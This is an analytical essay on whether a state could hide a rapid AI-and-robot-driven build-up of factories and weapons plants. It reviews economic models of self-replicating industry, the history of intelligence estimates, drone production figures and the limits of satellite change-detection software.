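# Could a rapid AI-enabled build-up of robot and weapons factories be hidden?

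## What would have to be hidden, and from whom

The question is whether a state could use artificial intelligence and robots to expand its factories and weapons production far faster than economies grow today without another state noticing in time to respond. Governments have long tried to count each other's shipyards, aircraft works and arsenals. Historians have since checked those estimates against archives in two cases, German air rearmament between the wars and Soviet forces in the Cold War. If AI could run factories and robots could staff them, a state would no longer have to find and train workers before it expanded, and a build-up that once took a decade might take a few years.

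An *industrial surge* is a rise in factory construction and output far faster than a country's normal growth. An *industrial explosion* is a surge that feeds on itself, because robots and automated factories build more of both. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, outlines an array of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Together, the factories could reproduce the whole array, perhaps doubling it in about a year at first, though probably no single robot would copy itself. The note suggests that if this process ran fast, a nation that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world.

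Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had put the military side more starkly in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Much of his case rests on new kinds of weapon, but he also expects fast-multiplying robot factories to let the leading state win on sheer quantity, with "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". He thinks thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile could blunt even a nuclear arsenal. He adds in a footnote that a treaty-breaker could gain a huge edge by secretly starting a crash programme, though he is referring to AI development rather than drone plants. He mostly assumes, rather than argues, that such a programme could be kept secret.

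Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume nearly the opposite in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that rival powers will watch each other's AI projects and sabotage any that threatens to give one state a monopoly of power, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This works only if rivals can detect such projects, and they are fairly confident that rivals can. They write that satellites would easily observe an American superintelligence project in a desert compound. To tell a threatening project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers, they would add espionage, inspections and mutual observation like that under the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory.

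Others doubt that a rival's progress is so easy to see. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress, since a better algorithm can replace a great deal of hardware. He adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to report, and from many laboratories at once. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common belief that great powers will have a clear sense of the scale, scope and speed of a rival's advances.

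This dispute is about AI projects. Arnold's point about algorithms applies poorly to factories, because a drone plant, unlike an algorithm, needs a site, electricity and regular deliveries of material. His points about speed and dispersal apply rather well, but how much they matter depends on what the rival needs to find out.

### Five questions inside one

"Detecting" a build-up means answering at least five questions:

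1. **Existence:** is a build-up under way at all?
2. **Location:** where are the plants?
3. **Size:** how much can they make, how much do they make, and how much has piled up?
4. **Purpose:** are they for war, for trade, or for whichever their owner later prefers?
5. **Pace:** how fast will the build-up grow, and where will it stop?

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's board of estimators, gave the standard illustration of why some of these are harder than others. He imagined an officer briefing his superiors on a new airfield that a reconnaissance aircraft has photographed. The officer can give its position almost exactly and the length of its longest runway, 10,000 feet, which Kent treats as close to indisputable fact. The officer has to infer that the airfield is military, because only military aircraft stand on it and its support area resembles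 those of known bases. In Kent's view, this evidence makes the judgement about 90 per cent certain. Photographs cannot settle whether the runways will be lengthened and the field turned into a strategic staging base, because the owners may not have decided yet.

Factories fit this pattern, except that their output, unlike the length of a runway, cannot be seen from above. Estimating its size therefore takes more inference than it did in Kent's example.

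Suppose analysts in state B find six identical assembly halls going up beside a railway in state A. They count and locate the halls correctly, and their estimate of 500 drones a day, based on floor area and lorry traffic, is close. State A announces that the drones are for farms, and the analysts correctly disbelieve it. But they forecast that A will stop at ten halls, enough to re-equip its army, and eighteen months later A has forty. State B noticed the build-up early but still planned its air defences for a quarter of the drone production it ended up facing.

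Analysts must also convey their judgements about purpose and pace to the people who act on them, and vague wording can do real harm. In 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour of an attack, but the head of the State Department's planning staff had understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

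### Capacity, output and stock

The size of a build-up can mean three different quantities, which estimates often confuse. *Capacity* is what plants could make in a given period, *output* is what they do make, and *stock* is the opening stock plus output, minus whatever the owner has used, lost or sold. If a plant can make 1,000 drones a month but makes only 600, it adds 6,000 to the stock in ten months. An analyst who inferred the plant's capacity from the size of the building and assumed it ran at full capacity would report 10,000.

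Official statisticians distinguish capacity from output. The Federal Reserve Board's *Capacity Utilization* series defines capacity as "sustainable maximum output", the most a plant can keep up on a realistic work schedule, allowing for normal downtime and assuming it can get its inputs. Dividing output by capacity gives the utilisation rate, which was 75.8 per cent for US manufacturing in the second quarter of 2026. A survey behind these figures also covers emergency capacity. According to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs*, about 7,500 establishments report their actual production, their full production capability and the production they think they could reach in a national emergency. The Defense Department uses the results to judge whether industry could meet emergency demand.

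Figures for Ukraine's drone production vary widely even though the government advertises it. A senior defence ministry official said that four million drones a year was nowhere near enough and that 20 million was possible if allies helped (Korshak, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*, June 2026). Six weeks later President Zelensky put production at 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Later that month, *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) gave an expected 6 to 7 million for the year, counting only small first-person-view attack drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Some of the gap comes from what each speaker counted as a drone. The 20 million figure was what Ukraine hoped to make, or could make with outside funding,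 rather than actual output.

Orders can also be a misleading measure of output. In October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry reported that its procurement agency's drone orders were 5.5 times their level of a year earlier, while deliveries were almost 3.7 times theirs, according to Powers in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. Anyone who treated orders as output would have overstated the growth by about two-thirds. The headline also overstates the growth, since a volume 3.7 times the old one has risen by 270 per cent.

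None of this would have established the pace of the build-up. Six weeks after the ministry's announcement, industry officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Ukraine's defence industry had probably hit a ceiling (Vivdych, 2026).

### Missing it, imagining it, or getting the number wrong

A rival trying to tell whether a build-up exists can miss a real one (a false negative) or believe in one that is not there (a false positive). AI Frontiers gives an example of each for AI. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American agencies might fail to notice a powerful new model design, and respond too late or not at all. With factories, a neighbour might mistake a delivery-drone plant for a weapons factory, or the reverse.

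If a state accepts weaker evidence of a build-up, it will miss fewer real ones but also believe in more that don't exist. Only better evidence reduces both errors, so the quality of a state's observations matters much more here than its vigilance.

On size, being wrong is a matter of degree. Abbot Smith (1969), in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, who worked on such estimates at the CIA, put the difficulty neatly. Suppose an estimate gives the Soviets 500 missiles of some type and they turn out to have 510. Few people would call that a failure, but how many more than 500 would it take? Smith offered no cut-off. A ratio avoids the need for one:

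*estimate ratio = estimate ÷ true figure found later*

Smith's hypothetical estimate, divided by the true figure, gives a ratio of 0.98. A ratio above 1 means the estimate was too high, and a ratio below 1 means it was too low. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally large errors in proportion, because one estimate is double the true figure and the other is half of it, even though 2 is further from 1. If a rival misses a build-up entirely, the ratio is zero. If a rival reports a build-up that doesn't exist, the true figure is zero and the ratio is undefined, so false alarms need separate treatment.

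Forecasts need a separate ratio. In the invented case above, state B scored 1 on the halls already standing beside the railway and 0.25 on those not yet built. Smith called the projection of weapon numbers "the most precarious of all estimative exercises", especially beyond the first two or three years. He was writing about forces that grew at the speed of ordinary industry, whereas plants that doubled every year would multiply capacity by four to eight in that time.

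### Who is watching, and with what

Intelligence services have the widest reach, since they can combine satellites, intercepts and spies, and they report directly to the governments that would have to act. Commercial satellite firms photograph much of the same ground for customers. Independent analysts at universities and research institutes study those pictures alongside public records and publish what they find. Traders in metals, chips and machine tools watch for unusual orders, because a surge would move prices. Journalists talk to officials, suppliers and workers, which is how the news of Ukraine's ceiling became public.

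*What is Intelligence?*, a page from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, lists six sources of intelligence: signals, imagery, measurement and signature, human, open-source and geospatial. Four of these cover most of what someone monitoring factories would use.

- **Images** fix a plant's position and outline, and repeated images show it growing.
- **Intercepted signals** can catch a ministry and its plants discussing orders and schedules.
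- **Human informants**, whom the US agencies' *How the IC Works* calls the oldest method of collection, can describe what happens under the roof and sometimes what the leadership wants.
- **Published data**, such as trade figures and company accounts, give totals for whole industries.

Images, informants and published data each leave gaps. Images can show that a factory exists and where it is, but they are weaker evidence of how fast a build-up is going. An informant in the right ministry may know the plan, but only once there is one. Published data rarely show where plants are. The US Census Bureau, for example, is not allowed to release survey answers that would identify a particular plant. A government could also stop publishing data, though a sudden gap in the figures would give analysts a reason to look harder.

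### Three routes to a surge

What there is to see depends on how a state goes about the expansion.

Running existing plants harder, with more shifts and less idle machinery, raises output without adding buildings, but only up to a limit. With utilisation at 75.8 per cent, American manufacturers could raise output by about a third before they reached capacity as the Federal Reserve Board defines it, and somewhat further for as long as they could sustain emergency hours. AI might raise that limit by making the same plants and workers more productive. Forethought guesses, very loosely, that AI-directed human labour could increase physical output tenfold before robots take over the work.

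A state can also *convert* civilian plants to make weapons, which changes the machines inside a building but may leave its outline as it was. This is easiest where the product is *dual-use*, able to serve civilian and military purposes with little change. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that military robots of quite different shapes rely on similar manufacturing, possibly down to the same actuators (the motors that move a joint), batteries and sensors. By its figures, Chinese firms took close to 90 per cent of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025. But the two leading firms sold little more than 5,000 robots each, so there is not yet much humanoid capacity to convert. A big industrial base also does not turn into weapons output by itself. Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output* (2026) quotes the official in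 charge of building an American drone industry as admitting that production is still a fraction of Ukraine's, even though a quarter of US manufacturing capacity is idle.

The state can also build new automated plants. This is the only one of the three routes that leaves new buildings, cleared ground, access roads and power connections. It is also the only one that can sustain an industrial explosion for long, because existing floor space is limited. But new construction need not come first, since the early robots could be made in existing buildings. Forethought points out that today's price for a robot already includes the rent of factory space, and that robot makers would have to build new factories only once they were producing at scale.

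## How fast AI-run factories could grow

How fast automated factories could build more automated factories depends mainly on how much equipment they need and how much new equipment they produce in a year. A May 2025 Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar estimates this from a few round figures, and Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US government accounts covering about 400 industries. Both find that a fully automated industrial economy could double in about a year with today's machinery, whereas physical output now takes decades to double.

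Both make the large assumption that AI and robots can do every physical job involved. Binder argues that an AI able to do any remote job could also operate a robot, because remote work already includes tasks that need spatial reasoning and real-time control. Hardware is not the main obstacle either, since people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. But the AI-controlled robots Binder describes fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which are much simpler tasks than building a factory.

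### From better-run workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and microphones and advising each one on the job. They guess that output rises tenfold at this stage, based on multiplying three factors. Workers perform closer to the level of today's best (about 2×), firms become as well run as the best firms (about 3×), and people whose office jobs AI has taken move into manual work (about 2×). The product is 12, which they round to 10.

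That looks generous. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from the technical series behind Binder's essay, uses official statistics to compare American plants. A plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 per cent more from its inputs than the average plant, and only about a third of the variation between plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. Davidson and Hadshar also do not work out whether supplies of machines, steel and electricity could keep pace with such productive workers.

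In the second stage, robots replace human labour, including in making robots, and growth becomes self-reinforcing. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries as production rose, they think the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things and might double in number in days or weeks. The evidence for this speed is an analogy with animals. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Nobody has a design for such machines, so the one-year figure for ordinary robot factories is the better guide for planning how to detect a hidden build-up.

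### Two routes to a one-year doubling

Davidson and Hadshar reach that figure in two ways. One compares the value of a factory's equipment and buildings with its *value added*, which is the value of what it makes minus the value of what it buys in. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that takes the form of new factories, the stock of factories doubles in a year. If it adds half as much, doubling takes two years. So the doubling time is capital divided by value added. (Their summary table prints the fraction upside down, though their worked example has it the right way up.)

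For American manufacturing, they give value added of $2.6 billion in 2022 and capital of $5.4 billion, but they must mean trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), from the St Louis Federal Reserve's database, puts manufacturing value added at $2.67 trillion that year, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes official data, puts manufacturing's fixed assets at $5.46 trillion. Dividing capital by value added still gives about two years, because both figures are off by the same factor.

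The capital figure includes intellectual property, which official US accounts count as fixed investment along with structures and equipment, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) explains. Leaving out intellectual property would shorten the doubling time. But the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers with ore and electricity would also have to double, which would lengthen it.

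Davidson and Hadshar then make several corrections:

- **Building time.** Complex factories often take more than a year to build. They treat this as a small factor, because very ambitious ones have gone up faster.
- **Labour.** They put human labour at very roughly half the cost of making capital goods, and expect robots to cost less. They think running factories day and night would more than make up for it. Manufacturing wages in 2022 were $1.02 trillion, according to FRED's *Wages and salaries* (2026). That is 38 per cent of value added before benefits, so half is a little high but not unreasonable.
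- **Better management.** They guess that superhuman AI control of machines and robots could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

The last correction does most of the work. Without it, their estimate would stay close to two years.

Their other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of making another. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock would do three times as much work, and matching the best workers would double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months.

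Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling time of five months is too short, for two reasons. Robot makers today spread a factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, each new factory must pay for itself within that year, which makes factory space about ten times as expensive per robot. Building quickly also costs more, and a five-month doubling would require new factories to be built in weeks. These two adjustments raise the estimate to between one and two years, and replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI lowers it to about a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than their other one. At the end of their appendix, they write that the first doubling will likely take "a few years", which is longer than the figure in their main text and probably a fairer reading of the evidence.

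### Counting what every industry needs

Adding up value in dollars does not show whether an economy makes the right things. A country with large food and clothing industries has a lot of manufacturing capital, but a bakery cannot produce machine tools. Binder's method accounts for this by tracking what each industry needs from every other industry.

An *input-output table* has a row for each product and a column for each industry. The column for aluminium smelting, for instance, shows how much electricity, ore and machining the smelters bought. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could remobilise, and a rival would now ask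 a similar question about AI-run factories.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. A toy economy with two industries illustrates his result, with machine shops making machines and steel mills making steel. Robots count as machines, so the supply of human workers doesn't limit growth, and the example assumes that nothing wears out.

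- Each machine in a machine shop makes one new machine a year, using two tonnes of steel.
- Each machine in a steel mill makes four tonnes of steel a year.

Suppose the economy has 150 machines, split between machine shops and steel mills. With 75 in each, it makes 75 new machines a year and has steel left over. With 120 in the shops and 30 in the mills, steel runs short and it makes only 60. The best split is 100 in the shops and 50 in the mills, which makes 100 new machines a year and uses all the steel. If those machines start work at the end of the year, the number of machines grows by 67 per cent a year and doubles in about 16 months. If each one started work as soon as it was finished, the number would double in a little over 12 months.

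For hundreds of industries the same search takes the form of an equation:

*x = Ax + Dx + gBx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. For each unit of an industry's output, *A* gives the materials used up, *D* the replacements for what wears out, and *B* the buildings and equipment needed. The goal is to find the mix of industries *x* that allows the largest growth rate *g*. Dividing 0.69 by *g* gives the doubling time in years.

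*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the opening post of the technical series, applies this to 398 American industries using the tables for 2017, the latest detailed set. It adds two more industries, robots and computing, to stand in for human workers. With allowances for poorer ores, a costlier power supply and construction delays, the economy would double in 1.2 years if plants ran at the emergency rates the Census Bureau asks about in its survey. If plants never stopped, it would double in nine months. People would consume some of the output, however, and in Binder's essay an economy that reinvested only half of what it made would double every 20 months.

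The price of robots affects these results less than one might expect, because robots and chips are a small part of everything the economy would have to build. Even so, by Part 1's figures, a tenfold rise in their cost would lengthen the doubling time at current operating rates from about 15 months to just over two years, so the essay understates the effect in claiming that such a rise would not matter significantly. The method also gives similar results for other rich countries. Binder found no reliable data for China but, replying to a reader, expected somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

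Part 3 drops the assumption that robot factories would copy today's methods. They could do without offices and driver's cabs and use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. The estimated doubling time then falls to between four and eight months. This estimate is much less certain than the one-year estimate, and some of the figures for how far designers could cut the cost of each type of equipment are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude.

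### Why the first doubling is slow

All these rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. Another version of the toy economy starts with only 30 machines in the machine shops and 120 in the steel mills, and most of its steel goes into consumer goods that people continue to buy. Each year it divides its new machines between shops and mills in the best proportion.

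| End of year | Machines in shops | Machines in mills | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 120 | 150 | |
| 1 | 50 | 130 | 180 | 20% |
| 2 | 83 | 147 | 230 | 28% |
| 3 | 139 | 174 | 313 | 36% |
| 4 | 231 | 221 | 452 | 44% |

The machine shops grow by 67 per cent a year from the beginning, but they start small, so the total takes nearly three years to double and then less than two years to double again.

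*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this more fully for the American economy, covering 71 industries and holding consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries, because they are already large and new power plants need a lot of capital. They take 4.3 years to double at current operating rates. If everything runs around the clock, they take 2.4 years, or about four with construction delays. The second doubling takes roughly half as long. In his essay, Binder also expects total output to take several years to double, partly because the machine tools needed to make robots are scarce.

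A government in an arms race could force people to consume less so that it can invest more, but in Part 2's model, investing more than about 70 per cent of output brings no further gain because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. Stripping existing buildings and equipment for parts saves no more than a few months.

But a state that only wants drones and missiles does not need to double its electricity supply. It needs machinery, metals and electronics, and machinery and metals grow fastest in the model. A rival that watched only for faster growth across the whole economy could therefore miss the early years of a weapons surge.

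### What could hold growth back

Construction delays limit growth more as growth gets faster. In a one-industry example in Part 3, a factory makes its own value in new equipment each year. If that equipment went to work at once, capital would double every eight months, but if it took a year to install, doubling would take about 15 months. Making the factory twice as productive would raise the growth rate by only 50% if installation still took a year. AI could remove the time spent on permits, and robot crews could work through the night, but concrete would still need time to set and furnace linings to cure.

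A single slow industry could have a similar effect. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* shows that the time an industry's capital takes to reproduce itself, counting everything it needs from its suppliers, sets an upper limit on the growth of the whole economy. One reader of Part 1 objected that advanced chips might be that industry, since chip plants are complex and take years to expand. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of total capital to slow growth much, but conceded that a bottleneck within a broader industry might not show up in the model. The objection seems stronger than the reply, because even a small share of capital can limit growth if nobody can build the chip-making machines any faster. A chip shortage would matter less, however, for a state that already has a stock of chips or whose robots can run on older ones.

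Some jobs may be impossible to automate. Binder argues that people freed from all the other jobs could do them. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This assumes that a former accountant, for example, could do the remaining jobs, which may not be true of the skilled trades most likely to be left over.

Economists who account for such gaps project far slower growth. In a preliminary paper, Jones and Tonetti find that automation makes growth accelerate over the next 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would be otherwise, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. They attribute this to "weak links". When tasks cannot easily replace one another, slow-improving human work limits output even after machines have taken over most other tasks. They warn that their numbers are likely to change, and that the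 weakest part of the paper is its estimate of the pace of automation, for which they used ChatGPT.

Jones and Tonetti disagree with Binder mainly about what AI will be able to do. If humans must still do some essential physical tasks, and human workers improve slowly, those tasks become weak links and growth stays modest. If robots can do all the essential physical tasks, nothing in Jones and Tonetti's argument rules out a yearly doubling. Part 1 fairly points out that people who expect slow growth are in effect assuming that some jobs will stay beyond the reach of machines. They could well be correct, but the disagreement is then about engineering more than economics. To matter to a rival, the weak links would also have to be in weapons production. A shortage of human nurses or teachers would hold back national income without delaying a drone plant.

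Regulation could slow this growth, but Binder doubts it could stop it, because a permissive country would gain so much over a strict one. Regulation would do even less to slow a military build-up, because the government that issues the permits is also the customer.

### Where production stands now

Robot production is still far from what these models describe. Davidson and Hadshar report that the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years, or about 12 per cent growth a year. By May 2025 firms had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids in all. But prices are falling towards the levels the models assume. According to Binder, the Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

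Part 2's round-the-clock scenario has more than 20 million robots at work after about four years. That is at least 200 times the total number of humanoids made by May 2025, and implies a doubling roughly every six months. Epoch AI, a research group whose work Part 2 uses as a check, considered it plausible that 5 to 15 million humanoids a year could be made by 2030, but only if demand surged. It put the doubling time for mature types of robot at 10 to 16 months. The early growth in Part 2 therefore looks optimistic, even allowing for the first robots coming from converted car and electronics plants.

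Most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla's plant in Shanghai, the usual example of a fast build, took 168 days according to Part 1. The same post suggests that robot crews might build large plants in three to six months.

Factory building can also surge without robots. American private spending on factory buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, then slipped to $219 billion in 2025, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment* (2026). While that spending nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024, manufacturing value added rose by 19 per cent. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. A rival who took the construction boom for the start of an industrial explosion would have been wrong.

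### How much of the growth would show

Sustained growth at these rates requires a lot of construction, because buildings and other structures make up about half of the capital in Part 1's model.

At first, the build-up would probably look like an ordinary fluctuation in national totals. Suppose an automated sector starts with 1 per cent of American manufacturing's fixed assets, or about $57 billion, and doubles every year. If half of what it adds is structures, it would build about $28 billion worth in the first year. That is 13 per cent of what American firms spent on factory buildings in 2025, and much less than the $78 billion increase in that spending in 2023. In the third year the sector would add about $110 billion of structures, and in the fourth about $220 billion, as much as all the country's factory building in 2025.

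A smaller start would postpone that point. If investors put only 0.1 per cent of national income a year into the automated sector, Part 2 estimates that the economy would take about twelve years to double, compared with about five at the highest plausible rate of investment. A state that wanted to stay unnoticed could choose the slower course, but it would give up most of the speed that made the build-up worth hiding. A satellite might still photograph a single large site years before the sector visibly affected national figures.

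## How new factories are seen from space

States have photographed one another from orbit since the American CORONA satellites of 1960, and companies now sell images of almost any place on Earth. But a satellite may pass over a new factory dozens of times before anyone works out what the pictures show. After builders clear a site, a satellite images it, a person or program spots the change, an analyst identifies the building, and someone keeps watching it. Imaging is now the easy step, and most of the delay comes from spotting the change and working out what it means.

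### From bare ground to a finished roof

IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, set out to automate the search with a programme called SMART (Space-based Machine Automated Recognition Technique). Its first test case was heavy construction, which includes factories, warehouses and power stations but also shopping centres, schools and blocks of flats. *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset the programme built to train and test its software. A site counts if the disturbed land covers more than 8,000 square metres, slightly larger than a football pitch. Each site passes through *site preparation* (when crews clear and level the ground), *active construction* and *post construction*.

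The programme was meant to use finer stages than these, but the people labelling the images could not reliably tell the finer stages apart. They also had to find many sites by eye in old Google Earth pictures, because official databases of building projects were often incomplete or unreliable.

Projects in the dataset lasted about two years on average, and a typical one had 35 labelled images, or roughly one every three weeks. At that rate, Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took 168 days to build, would have appeared in about eight images. A plant that robot crews built in three months would appear in about four, which is enough to see a factory being built if someone is looking at the right place.

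### What each sensor records

The more ground a satellite covers, the blurrier its images tend to be. In the table below, the figures for optical satellites come from Goldberg and colleagues, and the radar interval comes from *Detecting the Presence of Vehicles and Equipment in SAR Imagery* (Harner, Groener and Pritt, 2020).

| Sensor | What it records | Pixel width | Usual interval | What defeats it |
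|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 (optical) | Reflected sunlight | 15–30 m | 15 days | Cloud, darkness, small sites |
| Sentinel-2 (optical) | Reflected sunlight | 10 m at best | 5–10 days | Cloud, darkness, fine detail |
| Planet (optical) | Reflected sunlight | 3–5 m | 1 day | Cloud, darkness, cost |
| WorldView (optical) | Reflected sunlight | 0.3–0.5 m at best | 1–6 months | Cloud, darkness, long gaps |
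| Sentinel-1 (radar) | Echoes of its own radio pulses | About 20 m | 12 days | Metal roofs, cluttered scenes |
| Landsat (thermal) | Heat given off by surfaces | About 100 m | About two weeks | Cloud, buildings no warmer than their surroundings |
| VIIRS (night lights) | Visible light after dark | About 750 m | 1 day | Cloud, moonlight, unlit plants |

An assembly hall 200 metres long and 100 metres wide would fill 200 of Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels, enough to show that there is a new building but too few to show what kind it is. In WorldView's sharpest images it would fill at least 80,000 pixels, and an analyst could make out loading bays, pipes and parked lorries. It would fill two pixels in a Landsat thermal image and about a thirtieth of a pixel in a night-light image.

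The long intervals between WorldView images are due more to demand than to orbits, since its operator mainly photographs places that customers request. A company can photograph a place very often once it knows where to look. BlackSky, an American satellite firm, offers images of a location up to 15 times a day between dawn and dusk, according to its own engineers (McVicar, Avant and colleagues (2025), in *Smartflow*).

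Radar works at night and through cloud, so it fills the gaps that bad weather leaves in optical coverage. It can also show roughly how busy a site is. Harner and colleagues trained software to judge whether vehicles and equipment were present at a construction site from the texture of Sentinel-1 radar images, even though the images were too coarse to show individual machines clearly. However, they had to choose the location in advance.

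Thermal and night-light sensors would be less useful for detecting a drone factory than for detecting most heavy industry. A steel furnace or power station is far hotter than the ground around it, but a hall where robots assemble airframes may be barely warmer than a warehouse, and robots can work with most of the lights off. The sensors would be more useful for finding the smelters and power plants that supply the factory.

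### Searching a country

An analyst watching a known site has a record of how it used to look, can get sharp pictures of it, and can treat almost any change as relevant. Someone searching a whole country has none of these advantages, and most of the changes they see are irrelevant, such as ripening crops, flooding rivers and new schools.

*China's Expanding Missile Training Area*, from the Federation of American Scientists, shows how much work even a small search can take. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear weapons for the federation, spent part of two years mapping a missile training area near Jilantai that covers nearly 2,090 square kilometres, or about 1/4,600 of China. High-resolution images from Maxar, the firm behind WorldView, were too expensive for searching large areas, so he looked for new structures in free Sentinel images, updated every five days. He then bought access to sharper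 images to examine what he found.

Software can follow the same two steps. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the software company Kitware built for SMART. The system first searches images with 10-metre pixels for places where construction may be under way, then checks those places in images with 2-metre pixels. In the first step it discards sites smaller than 7,200 square metres or larger than 8 square kilometres. These limits remove many false detections, but anyone using the system to look for an industrial surge would have to raise the upper limit, because it might exclude the largest complexes.

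Searching satellite images of a large area takes little computing time. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) reports a search of all 119,000 square kilometres of Pennsylvania that took two hours on a single graphics card and found 3,200 fracking wells. At that speed, one card could search an area the size of China in about a week. A search of Crimea for aircraft took 12 hours because it needed sharper images. Fracking wells and aircraft are easier to recognise than weapons factories, because wells look much alike, as do aircraft, while a weapons factory can look like any other large shed.

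### How well the software finds construction

*Recall* is the share of real sites that a detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its detections that are real. The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high.

*WATCH Wide Area Terrestrial Change Hypercube* (Greenwell, 2024) tested another Kitware model on 17 regions from the SMART dataset, using free Landsat and Sentinel-2 images. The best version had an average F1 score of 43 per cent. If its precision and recall were equal, it would have missed more than half of the sites, and more than half of its detections would have been wrong. Regional scores ranged from zero to 71 per cent. On average, the model falsely marked 2.5 per cent of the area it searched as construction.

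Even these scores overstate how well the model would provide early warning, because it judged whether construction was under way at a given time using 11 images spread from three years before to three years after. The GeoWATCH system merges each satellite's images from a whole year into one picture for its first search, which helps to remove cloud and noise. If a state built a factory in three months, such a system might not report it until the factory had been running for much of a year. Detection would be harder using only the last few weeks of images.

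The scores also date from early in the programme. Over 18 months, Crall and colleagues improved their search scores both in the regions they trained on and in regions that outside evaluators had kept from them. BlackSky has released no accuracy figures for its own SMART model. It said in January 2024 that its tools from the programme were analysing more than 20 per cent of the Earth's surface (Via Satellite (2024)), but that figure doesn't measure how much they find. American agencies can probably do at least as well as the public scores, because the programme's last phase was meant to pass the technology on to other parts of the US government, which can add sharper images and secret sources.

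Later work reports higher scores on easier tasks. *TEMPO* (2025), which maps the world's buildings every quarter, identified patches of ground that had buildings with 79 per cent precision and 92 per cent recall. Finding new buildings is much harder. Few patches gain a building in any given quarter, so if an analyst subtracts one map from the next, a small number of errors that appear in only one map could outnumber the real changes.

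Kashyap and Wasu (2026), in *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection*, tested whether deliberately simple software could tell if a building had changed between two images of the same place. It was right about 83 per cent of the time. A program that always answered "no change" would have been right 64 per cent of the time, because 36 per cent of the test pairs showed change. In a real search, change would be far rarer. Kashyap and Wasu also stress that the images show physical change, but not whether anyone had permission to build. The images also cannot show whether a building is for civilian or military use.

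Language models may eventually help with identification. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) turned the SMART labels into 65,511 questions about single images and about 2.3 million about pairs of images. The researchers want a model that can infer, for example, that a completed building is probably a data centre. They have not yet published results, and the model they adapted is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Better models will get more out of each image, but 10-metre pixels may show little that distinguishes a drone factory from a furniture factory.

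### Why small error rates matter

Even good software would have to find a few weapons plants among a great many building sites. The SMART programme's larger dataset marks more than 28,500 construction sites in 183,000 square kilometres. If it covers the same seven and a half years as the programme's main dataset, a country with 3 million square kilometres of land developed at the same rate would start about 60,000 large projects a year.

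Suppose 60 of these are secret weapons plants, and software for spotting suspicious sites flags 90 per cent of them (54) and 2 per cent of the other sites (about 1,200). Analysts then have to check about 23 flagged sites for each weapons plant they find. If each check takes two working days, about 11 analysts could check them all in a year.

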